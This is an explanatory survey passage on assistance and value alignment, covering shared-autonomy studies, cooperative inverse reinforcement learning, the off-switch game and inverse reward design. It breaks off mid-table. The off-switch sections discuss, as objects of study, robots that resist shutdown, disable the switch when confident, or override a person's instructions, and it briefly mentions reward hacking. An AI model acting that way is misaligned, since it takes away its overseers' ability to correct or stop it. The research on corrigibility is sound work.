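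Javdani and colleagues think this limitation does little harm when the person uses a joystick. The person is steering all the time, so the robot keeps getting evidence without having to look for it. They also expected a robot that kept asking questions to frustrate people, and they liked that theirs would never oppose the person just to see how she reacted. In 2012, Dragan and Srinivasa had instead suggested that, because people respond to what the robot does, a robot might deliberately act in a way that would reveal which of its guesses was right.

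QMDP is less suitable when the robot has to seek out evidence of the person's goal. For example, a household robot gets no steady joystick input while its owner is at work, and a wrong guess could be hard to undo by the time she comes home.

### Faster help that users did not prefer

Javdani and colleagues compared their method with policy blending in a study of ten people, nine men and one woman. All had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. With each method, participants picked up a canteen, a block and a glass once each, using one joystick for horizontal movement and another for height. Half started with blending and half with the new method. Both methods used the same algorithm to predict the goal, so they differed in how the robot used the prediction.

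People finished significantly faster with the new method (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). Part of the advantage may come from how the study implemented blending. It measured confidence by distance, with a cut-off, so it gave no help at the starting position, whereas the new method helped from the first moment. A better confidence measure for blending might have narrowed the gap.

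The researchers expected people to prefer the new, faster method, but the average ratings favoured blending. Asked on a scale of 1 to 7 whether they would like to use each system, people gave blending an average of 4.9 and the new method 4.1. When they compared the two directly, on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method) with 4 as neutral, the average was 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people preferred blending. It also doesn't support the prediction that they would prefer the new method, even though they recognised that it was faster.

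The comments and recordings suggest why. People felt more in control with blending, and one complained that the new method seemed to have a mind of its own. Some of those who liked the new method had changed how they worked, letting the robot approach the objects and pushing the joystick only to correct its choice. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. In one recorded case, the person would have done so even if the robot had identified the right object, because it was taking a route she didn't want. She cared about how the robot reached the object, but its simple distance-based cost function only accounted for which object it reached.

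This matters for alignment because the robot reduced time and effort, as its designers intended, but their measure of success left out people's control over how the task was done. The penalty for departing from the joystick command was meant to represent people's wish for control, but it may have been too weak or the wrong kind. Javdani and colleagues proposed finding out exactly what dissatisfied people, changing the cost function to reflect it, and learning a separate cost function for each user.

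People may also accept help more readily when they can see what it is for. One participant in the 2012 blending study said that assistance was good if you could tell the robot was doing the right thing. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) addresses this with robots whose motion, as they assist, shows the goal they have inferred.

### Hidden goals outside robotics

Computer scientists at Oregon State University reached a very similar model without a robot arm. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues wanted a general theory of software and household assistants, which until then had mostly been designed separately for each task. A shorter conference version, published in 2007, mentions helping people with dementia as one use.

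In Fern and colleagues' *hidden-goal Markov decision process*, a person and an assistant take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not her goal. They share one objective, so all rewards are defined from the person's point of view. The assistant can also do nothing, which is the right choice when no available action is likely to help. Fern and colleagues distinguish assistance from imitation. A good secretary learns the boss's habits to help her, and doesn't usually try to do the boss's job.

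Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved that finding the best action in this model is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a certain outcome. It is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists believe that no fast method can solve it in general. The proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help, whereas real people usually reveal their goals sooner.

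The researchers therefore studied an easier case, in which the assistant offers help before each of the person's actions. She accepts the help if it suits her goal and can ignore it without penalty if it doesn't. The assistant does well by simply offering the help that suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Each rejection cuts the total probability of the remaining goals by at least half. With 1,000 equally likely goals, she will reject at most nine offers before the assistant knows what she wants. This guarantee assumes that she never does anything unsuited to her goal, which is a stricter assumption than the noisily rational model makes.

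For the general case, Fern and colleagues averaged the cost of each action over the possible goals. Javdani and colleagues used the same rule, called QMDP, a year later. Both groups took it from 1990s research on POMDPs, and Javdani and colleagues cite the 2010 paper as related work outside robotics. Fern and colleagues say the rule often leads the assistant to do nothing when the goal is very unclear. Javdani and colleagues' robot arm moved forward in the same situation because it had a movement that helped with every goal.

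Twelve computer science students tested the assistants in two simple computer games. In one, they walked across a grid of 49 squares to collect wood, food or gold and had to open a door to leave each square, while the assistant tried to open the right door for them. Two versions of the assistant saved 55% and 51% of the actions needed without help. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant given the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, the students cooked one of eight recipes, and the two versions saved 64% and 54%. The version that saved more in the kitchen also acted more readily while the recipe was still uncertain.

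Students said they liked that the system tolerated their choice of less efficient routes, which is quite different from the complaints about the robot arm. One possible reason is that a person can walk past an open door, but a joystick user can't ignore an arm that is already moving. (The kitchen assistant's actions were harder to ignore, so this explanation doesn't cover the whole study.)

Fern and colleagues also measured how much the assistant lost by not planning ahead to learn more about the goal. In simulations of the door game, a version that looked several steps ahead saved 62% of actions, up from 54%, but took 2.6 seconds rather than 0.03 to choose each action. In the kitchen there was no significant difference. These results suggest that an assistant can often manage without seeking information, at least when the person is constantly active. None of the assistants could ask questions,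 so the tests don't show how much asking would have helped.

The third test used a simulated user and real records of 810 requests to open or save files, with 226 folders. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions as the user clicked. The simulated user needed 1.23 clicks on average to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 for an existing program built for this task and 2.6 for the Windows default.

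Later household assistants use the same structure. In *NOPA* (2023), a helper infers a person's goal from her actions while helping her. It weighs the probability that a state of the house would satisfy her goal against the effort its own actions require.

### People who respond to the help

The 2014 hidden-goal model and the 2015 robot method both assume that the person behaves as if the assistant weren't there. This makes her actions easy to interpret, because each one depends only on her goal and the state of the world. But in the joystick study, some people learned to leave most of the work to the robot, which contradicts the assumption. A weak push could therefore mean either that the person is relying on the robot or that she is undecided.

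*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) gave the robot a model of how people adapt, in which the person remembers only recent interactions and may change her strategy in response to the robot. The robot tries to guide her towards a more effective strategy, sometimes against her preference, while keeping her trust. This could make the pair more effective, but the robot's task is then less clearly to find out what she wants. If she changes her strategy, the robot can't easily tell whether she has found a better way or has just stopped resisting.

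*More Than Irrational* (2025) allows for a person whose memory limits lead her to act on false beliefs. If she opens the wrong cupboard, she may have forgotten where the cup is, and a robot that assumed she remembered would infer the wrong goal. The assistant estimates her limits as she acts, and uses this to decide whether a hint is worth the interruption. It can suggest an action, remind her of something or do nothing. A reminder leaves the next move to her, so she keeps the control that some of the joystick users missed having.

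Javdani and colleagues had assumed that the person chooses her inputs without considering how the robot will respond. They hoped to drop this assumption by treating shared autonomy as a stochastic game, in which she also takes the robot's response into account. She could then use the joystick both to steer the robot and to teach it what she wants.

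## Assistance games, in which the robot does not know its objective

A year after Javdani and colleagues proposed treating shared autonomy as a game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined a game called *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). In CIRL, a person and a robot act together and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Many researchers now call games of this kind *assistance games*.

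Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with ordinary IRL as a route to alignment. First, a robot that learns a person's reward function and adopts it as its own will want coffee when she does, when it should want her to have coffee. Giving the robot the fixed aim of maximising her reward solves this. Second, IRL assumes she acts efficiently, as if the robot weren't there, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. She would teach the robot better by explaining the steps and showing it where the spare coffee is, and the robot would learn better by asking questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

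### The rules of the game

Formally, a CIRL game has these components:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle$$

$S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the human and the robot. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, which might describe how much the human prefers mugs to plates. $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$ is the reward for actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ in state $s$ if the true parameter is $\theta$. $P_0$ is a probability distribution over starting states and reward parameters, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

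The game starts with a state and a value of $\theta$ drawn at random from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the person sees $\theta$, which stays fixed. At every step both players see the state, choose an action, earn the same reward and see what the other did.

The solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. The person benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning only because a robot that knows what she wants earns more reward for both of them.

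### Why the robot's belief is enough

Team problems in which each player has private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen and what the other might think about that. In the worst case, computing time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

CIRL avoids most of this because the only private information is $\theta$, which the person sees once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore imagine a coordinator who sees everything except $\theta$. Before each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule, such as "reach for the mug if you prefer mugs, and otherwise wait". The coordinator is a single decision-maker who sees only part of the state, so the problem is a POMDP in which each state pairs a world state with a reward parameter.

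In a POMDP, the best choice depends on the past only through the belief about the hidden state. Here only $\theta$ is hidden, so some optimal pair of policies uses nothing from the past except the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

The coordinator is a mathematical device. A real person does not follow a policy worked out jointly for her and the robot, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players is infeasible. The POMDP is also still hard to solve, because at each step the coordinator has to consider every possible rule for choosing the person's action based on her reward. With three actions and six possible rewards, there are $3^6=729$ such rules.

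*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed the need to search through these rules. Its planner works backwards from the end of the game, so it has already computed how the robot will respond later to each of the person's actions. Since the person knows $\theta$, the planner can calculate her best action for each value of $\theta$ and discard the other rules. In a cooking game with two ingredients, the standard method took 4.4 seconds with two possible recipes and 395 seconds with three, and ran out of memory with four. The new method took 0.07, 0.11 and 0.16 seconds for the same problems, and 0.31 seconds with six recipes. It can also plan for a person who makes mistakes, provided that it is given a model of how her choices depend on the value of her options.

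### Why expert demonstrations can be poor lessons

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show that acting like an expert is not always the best way to teach. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$. At first, the robot considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

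If the person ignores the robot, she makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each when it is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples can conclude only that $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once the robot acts alone and will get no more evidence, it should act as if $\theta$ were the average of its belief. That average is 0.25, so the robot makes 90 staples.

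Suppose that $\theta$ is really 0.49, which means that she very slightly prefers staples:

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

Making one of each immediately loses her 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50. For other values of $\theta$, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, and making one of each leads to 51. These totals are equal at $\theta=41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each for every $\theta$ from 41/92 to 51/92. A robot that learns to expect this has no reason to change its responses, so the arrangement is stable.

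The example proves that expert demonstrations are sometimes the wrong ones to give, but teaching helps little on average, adding about 0.3 to an expected total of 69 over all values of $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly, even if the learning algorithm is built on the assumption that they won't.

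For larger problems they approximated the best lesson. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the person chooses the demonstration $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$\phi(\tau)^\top\theta-\eta\,\lVert\phi_\theta-\phi(\tau)\rVert^2$$

The first term is the reward the demonstration earns. In the second term, $\phi_\theta$ is the vector of feature totals the robot expects, on average, from someone with parameter $\theta$. A demonstration whose totals are very different from $\phi_\theta$ would mislead the robot, so the rule penalises it. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward the person will give up to be clear.

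They tested the rule in simulation. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then started from a random square and steered itself. It learned from the demonstration using Ziebart and colleagues' maximum-entropy method. The reward depended on either 3 or 10 features, and each condition used 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. In the example they show, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, which gave the robot little information about the rest of the grid. The instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward. Robots that learned from instructive demonstrations lost less reward and inferred a more accurate reward function than those that learned from expert ones (p < 0.0001 on all three measures).

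The robot also learned best when it assumed the teacher had an intermediate level of rationality. If it assumes the teacher acts randomly, it learns nothing from a demonstration, and if it assumes the teacher acts perfectly, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions that have the same best path. The tests used only a simulated teacher, which chose its demonstrations to suit the robot's learning method. A real teacher may not understand that method.

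### What CIRL adds to legible motion and hidden goals

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their approximate method analogous to Dragan and Srinivasa's legible motion, because both choose actions that help an observer infer the right hypothesis. In CIRL, though, the person does the signalling and the robot does the inferring, and the message is a reward function rather than the object that an arm is reaching for. CIRL also supplies a motive for being clear. Dragan and Srinivasa made legibility the objective and put a ceiling on its cost. In an exact solution to a CIRL game, clarity is worth exactly the extra reward that a better-informed robot will earn, so nobody has to choose a ceiling. (The approximate rule does need a trade-off, $\eta$, which the researchers tuned before the experiment.)

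"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (CIRL) treats Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model as a special case in which $\theta$ is the state that the person wants to reach. The hidden-goal model treats the person as part of the environment, whereas CIRL makes her a second decision-maker who can change her behaviour because the robot is learning from it. Under the hidden-goal model, the person in the office-supplies example would have no reason to make one of each item.

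This is evidence that CIRL belongs to the same line of work, but it does not establish how the idea arose. The text describes similarities and differences between CIRL and the two models, but contains no claim that CIRL was derived from either.

### The off switch

The same four researchers then applied the framework to a question about safety. A robot with a fixed objective seems to have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective, such as fetching coffee, if it is off. Alignment researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have its own reason to be corrigible. They say their model uses the type of cooperative objective that Fern and colleagues had studied.

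The robot moves first and has three options. It can take an action at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can tell her what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and the robot is uncertain about $U$. If she allows an action of value $U$ with probability $\pi(U)$, the robot's incentive to wait is

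$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U]-\max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

This is the expected value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two options.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the person always judges correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The incentive to wait is therefore 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either above or below zero. Waiting helps because her decision carries information about $U$. If she switched the robot off at random, waiting could never beat the best of the other options.

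Now suppose that she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time. She allows the good action with probability 0.6 and the bad one with probability 0.4, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2. That is no better than acting at once. The error rate at which the robot stops deferring depends on how confident it is:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, perfect judge | Value of waiting, judge wrong 5% of the time | Error rate at which waiting only ties |
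|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 1% |

With these payoffs, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. For example, a robot that is 90% sure should defer to a person who errs 5% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure should not.

For a robot whose belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general version of this trade-off:

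$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to allow better actions, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The paper's example of a person who should not have the switch is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has little uncertainty about its objective, which is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing so.

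A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In one set of calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty made it defer more readily but produce less value, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch result

The result assumes that the robot has a correct model of the person and of what she might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined what happens when a programmer gets the sign of the reward wrong. In some cases the robot has no incentive to shut down when the person presses the button, and in others it has an incentive to stop her from pressing it. This could happen if the error makes the robot certain that an action worth −10 is worth +10. When the person correctly tries to stop it, the robot interprets her decision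 as a mistake, and if it expects such mistakes, it will act without waiting for her.

One reply is to have the robot check whether its model predicts what people do, and stop acting if the model predicts badly. Carey accepts that this would block a bad plan as long as the check works. But a programming error could affect the check too, and a system that guards against only some kinds of error will still be incorrigible when others occur. Carey analysed only sign errors, but argues that many other mistakes could have similar effects and that some of them are realistic. The analysis can't establish how likely these mistakes are, which is an empirical question.

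Another objection, the *problem of fully updated deference*, applies even if the programmers make no mistakes. The name comes from an entry on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia with many articles on alignment, and *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites that entry. The robot defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. Once it has learned everything she can teach it, her decision gives it no new information, and it will do whatever is best according to its final belief. In the mathematics of the off-switch game, the incentive to wait likewise falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty shrinks, and a robot that is certain will defer only to a perfectly rational person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot has another source of information, it may disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

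They find it unsurprising that a robot that is certain of a person's preferences won't defer to her when she is fallible. If it really knows what she wants, she is better off when it prevents her mistakes. They add that a robot that knows her preferences may still lack facts she has, so she can see a disaster coming when it can't. Both replies are reasonable, but people want an off switch mainly for when the robot is confident and wrong, and neither reply gives the robot a reason to defer then.

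Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell questioned whether an obedient robot is desirable. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued that a robot that infers an imperfect person's underlying preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. Suppose each of her instructions names the object she wants 70% of the time. An obedient robot will then be right 70% of the time. If she asks three times for the same object and the robot goes by the majority of her instructions, it will be right 78% of the time, but it will disobey her latest instruction 21% of the time. The robot serves her well if the 70% figure is correct, but from the outside its disobedience looks the same as the behaviour that worried Carey.

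Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, recast the off-switch game so that the robot learns from the person's stated preferences. They prove that if she makes mistakes, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what she wants, which a system that produces a single best estimate doesn't do. They also point out that a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare may choose differently on different days, and the robot will mistake this for irrationality.

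For shutdown itself, Benavoli and colleagues propose a different kind of preference, in which no amount of task reward can outweigh an instruction to shut down. The robot's deference would then no longer depend on how much it has left to learn, which answers the objection about fully updated robots more directly than the original model does. They note that such a preference is hard to learn from data about people's choices, so designers would probably have to build it in.

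### Robots that expect to be taught

The optimal solution to a CIRL game requires the person and the robot to agree in advance on what her actions mean. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for a solution that people might reach without such an agreement. They used a model from cognitive science in which teachers choose examples with the learner in mind, and learners know this. A *pedagogic* person chooses her actions partly to teach the robot what she wants, and a *pragmatic* robot interprets them on that assumption, as a listener works out what a speaker meant.

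The person is noisily rational, as in most earlier work, but the value of her actions now includes their effect on the robot's belief $b$:

$$\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,Q(s,b,a_H,a_R;\theta)\right)$$

$$b'(\theta)\propto\pi_H(a_H\mid s,b,a_R;\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

The first line gives the probability that she chooses action $a_H$ if the true parameter is $\theta$, and the second gives the robot's updated belief $b'$. The equations depend on each other because the value $Q$ of her action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on why she would choose it. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and, at each step, look for a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. They also assume that she sees the start of the robot's movement before she acts, and they justify this with Dragan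 and Srinivasa's finding, from legibility research, that people can predict where a movement is going.

In their cooking example, the person wants soup and the robot believes that she wants salad. She waits for a turn. A robot using ordinary IRL learns too little from this and fails to make the soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so she must want soup. With four recipes, Fisac and colleagues calculated how often the pair would make the right meal:

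| Robot and person | Very noisy person ($\beta=1$) | $\beta=2.5$ | $\beta=5$ | Perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic person | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

Both rows are calculations about modelled people. The top row also assumes that the person ignores the robot's inferences, so the comparison changes her behaviour as well as the robot's. Malik and colleagues varied the person's behaviour and the robot's separately. Averaged over the ways the researchers had trained the robot, the pair succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated person taught. When she didn't teach, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and about 40% if she wasn't. A pilot study with real people found some signs of teaching, but the researchers call it very preliminary.

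The person and the robot may also settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person with a red button and a blue button who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object. Using the red button to mean the blue object would work if both sides expected it. People usually converge on the more natural pairing, but the two pairings are mathematically equally good.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, suggest using ordinary task behaviour as the starting point for the convention. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left. The person may want both remaining blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. They each place one block, and she goes first.

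A robot that takes her actions literally assumes that she simply builds what she wants. If she wants both blocks at the side, she must place hers there. If she wants one of each, she is equally likely to start with either. Let $b$ be the robot's initial probability that she wants both at the side. After she places a block at the side, it rises to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ starts at 0.2, it rises only to 0.33. The robot still believes she probably wants one block in each place, so it puts its own on top. If she had put hers on top instead, the robot would have put its own at the side, with the same result. When $b$ starts below one third, nothing she does can get both blocks at the side, and assuming she is more rational doesn't help.

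A pragmatic robot reasons one step further. Someone who wanted one of each would do better to start on top, because even a literal robot would then be sure of her goal. So if she puts the first block at the side, the pragmatic robot infers that she wants both there. This signal loses her no reward, since either first move is compatible with one of each. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that when every goal has its own signal that loses no reward, a single round of this reasoning finds an optimal solution to the whole game. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals and actions, far less than solving a general POMDP.

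Critics of pragmatic robots say that they depend too heavily on the person actually teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that, whether or not the model is accurate, such robots respond more to what people do and so give them more control. Their block example shows that this has a price. Suppose that people want both blocks at the side 20% of the time, that the robot knows this, and that everyone is otherwise rational. These are the chances of ending up with the right structure:

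| Robot | Person who just builds | Person who teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 80% | 80% |
| Pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

A person who wants one of each but doesn't know that her first move is a signal will send the wrong signal half the time. In this example, the pragmatic robot is better only if more than half of people teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac did not test whether real people do.

### Several people with different preferences

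When the robot serves one person, it can trust what she teaches it because both want the same thing. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues studied a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise some combination of their rewards. Each person cares only about her own reward, so the game is no longer fully cooperative, and she may gain by misrepresenting what she wants.

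A theorem from voting theory applies to assistance games with several people when their demonstrations matter little to them compared with what the robot does later. Any fixed rule for turning demonstrations into robot behaviour then leaves room for strategic behaviour, unless the rule allows only two outcomes or lets one person decide. In calculations for a small grid world where the robot pooled two people's demonstrations, one person did best by demonstrating honestly when their preferences were similar. When their preferences conflicted, she did better with a demonstration that did not match her own.

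People have less incentive to give misleading demonstrations when they earn real rewards while demonstrating, because pretending to want something else gets them worse results in the meantime. Fickinger and colleagues used this to design a rule that gives people reason to reveal their preferences, but it works only in a simplified setting.

### Larger games and assistants that ask questions

Most early assistance games had a handful of possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about $10^{400}$ possible goals in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Their assistant helps the player build a structure that it has never seen and that only the player knows. The assistant can give some help, such as digging a foundation, with little knowledge of the goal, much as Javdani and colleagues' robot arm could move forward before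 it knew which object the person wanted.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant with a program that imitates human players, on structures the assistant had not seen in training. On average, the simulated player took 158 actions and the assistant contributed 27% of the goal. The assistant did better than one trained with a carefully tuned version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

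*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to language models. The hidden parameter is a sentence stating what the user means by an ambiguous request. The paper's system, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several interpretations and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much each answer would improve its response. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, whereas Javdani and colleagues' robot never had a reason to ask.

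Suppose the most likely interpretation has a probability of 0.6, a correct response is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6. If a question would reveal the right interpretation, asking is worth 1 minus a penalty for the question, so REVOIR should ask if the penalty is less than 0.4. But suppose the user can correct a wrong response, correcting it carries the same penalty $k$ as answering a question, and the mistake does no other harm. Asking is then worth $1-k$, while acting first is worth $1-0.4k$ and is better, because she has to correct only four responses in ten.

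In tests on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when simulated users could correct its answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested it on household cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% of new users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask good questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification when the researchers let them reason for longer. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve an answer to a question they might have misunderstood.

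Language models played the users in all of these tests. On the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it can undervalue a question that helps only in combination with another.

To make planning practical, Laidlaw and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both give the assistant a fixed model of how the person behaves. The assistant is still uncertain about the reward, as in CIRL, but it treats the person as part of the environment, as in Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal model. She can answer questions and correct mistakes, but the assistant does not expect her to change her behaviour to teach it.

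## Inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence

In an assistance game, a person reveals what she wants by acting, teaching or answering questions. In practice, an engineer usually writes a reward function, watches what the robot does and adjusts the weights until the behaviour looks right. The robot treats the resulting function as the definition of its task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that the robot should treat it as evidence of what the engineer wants. The written function is a *proxy reward*, which may differ from the reward she intends. It is good evidence of what she wants in the situations she considered when writing it, but may be poor evidence about others.

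"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of Alice, an engineer building Rob, a robot that drives to a target. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. This works in her tests, but then Rob comes across lava. Alice didn't penalise lava because she hadn't thought of it, so a robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into it.

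*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 list of research problems by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, calls this kind of failure a *negative side effect*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also wanted to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dust might tip the dust out and collect it again.

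### From a written reward to a belief about the intended one

The method assumes that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the person is choosing a reward function instead of a movement. If $\tilde w$ stands for the weights she writes, $w^*$ for the true weights and $\tilde M$ for the training environment, then

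$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\right)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the vector of average feature totals for a robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, so $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$ is what its behaviour is really worth to her. The coefficient $\beta$ describes how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

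$$P(w\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,w^\top\tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

The weights Alice wrote affect this belief only through $\tilde\phi$, the behaviour they produce in training, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there provide the same evidence.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target. The short one crosses four squares, two of them grass, and the long one crosses six squares of dirt. Every square crossed gives a reward of −1. Alice adds a penalty of 2 for each grass square and leaves the weight on lava at 0, so Rob takes the long route. Rob doesn't know what lava is, so he thinks a lava square may be worth −10 or +10 to Alice. He also doesn't know whether she really minds grass, and he considers the four combinations equally likely. Let $\beta$ be 1, and suppose that half the proxies Alice could have written lead to the short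 route and half to the long one.

| What Alice really wants | Probability before | Chance that she writes a proxy leading to the long route | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass, lava worth −10 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Avoid grass, lava worth +10 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Grass is fine, lava worth −10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Grass is fine, lava worth +10 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Rob is now 88% sure that Alice wants it to avoid grass, but its belief about lava is still exactly 50–50. The map had no lava, so any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour, and the 0 that Alice left for lava is not evidence of whether she wants Rob to avoid it.

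The example is easy to calculate because there are only two routes. In general, $\tilde Z(w)$ sums $\exp(\beta w^\top\phi)$ over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate reward that gives every path a high score would seem probable whatever she wrote. There may be infinitely many proxies, and finding the behaviour each one produces requires solving a planning problem.

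Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the full sum with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The other adds up over the paths the robot could take instead of over proxies:

$$Z(w)=\left(\int_\xi\exp\left(w^\top\phi(\xi)\right)d\xi\right)^{\beta}$$

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues had used to model taxi drivers. The robot computes how it would behave in the training environment under Alice's proxy reward, treats that behaviour as if she had demonstrated it $\beta$ times, and infers her true reward from those demonstrations. A higher $\beta$ represents more trust in her as a designer.

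### Planning for the worst case

Knowing that the weight on lava is uncertain helps only if the robot's planning takes the uncertainty into account. Suppose Rob now has to choose between a direct route of four squares, one of them lava, and a detour of six dirt squares:

| Route | Score if lava is worth −10 | Score if lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through lava | −14 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
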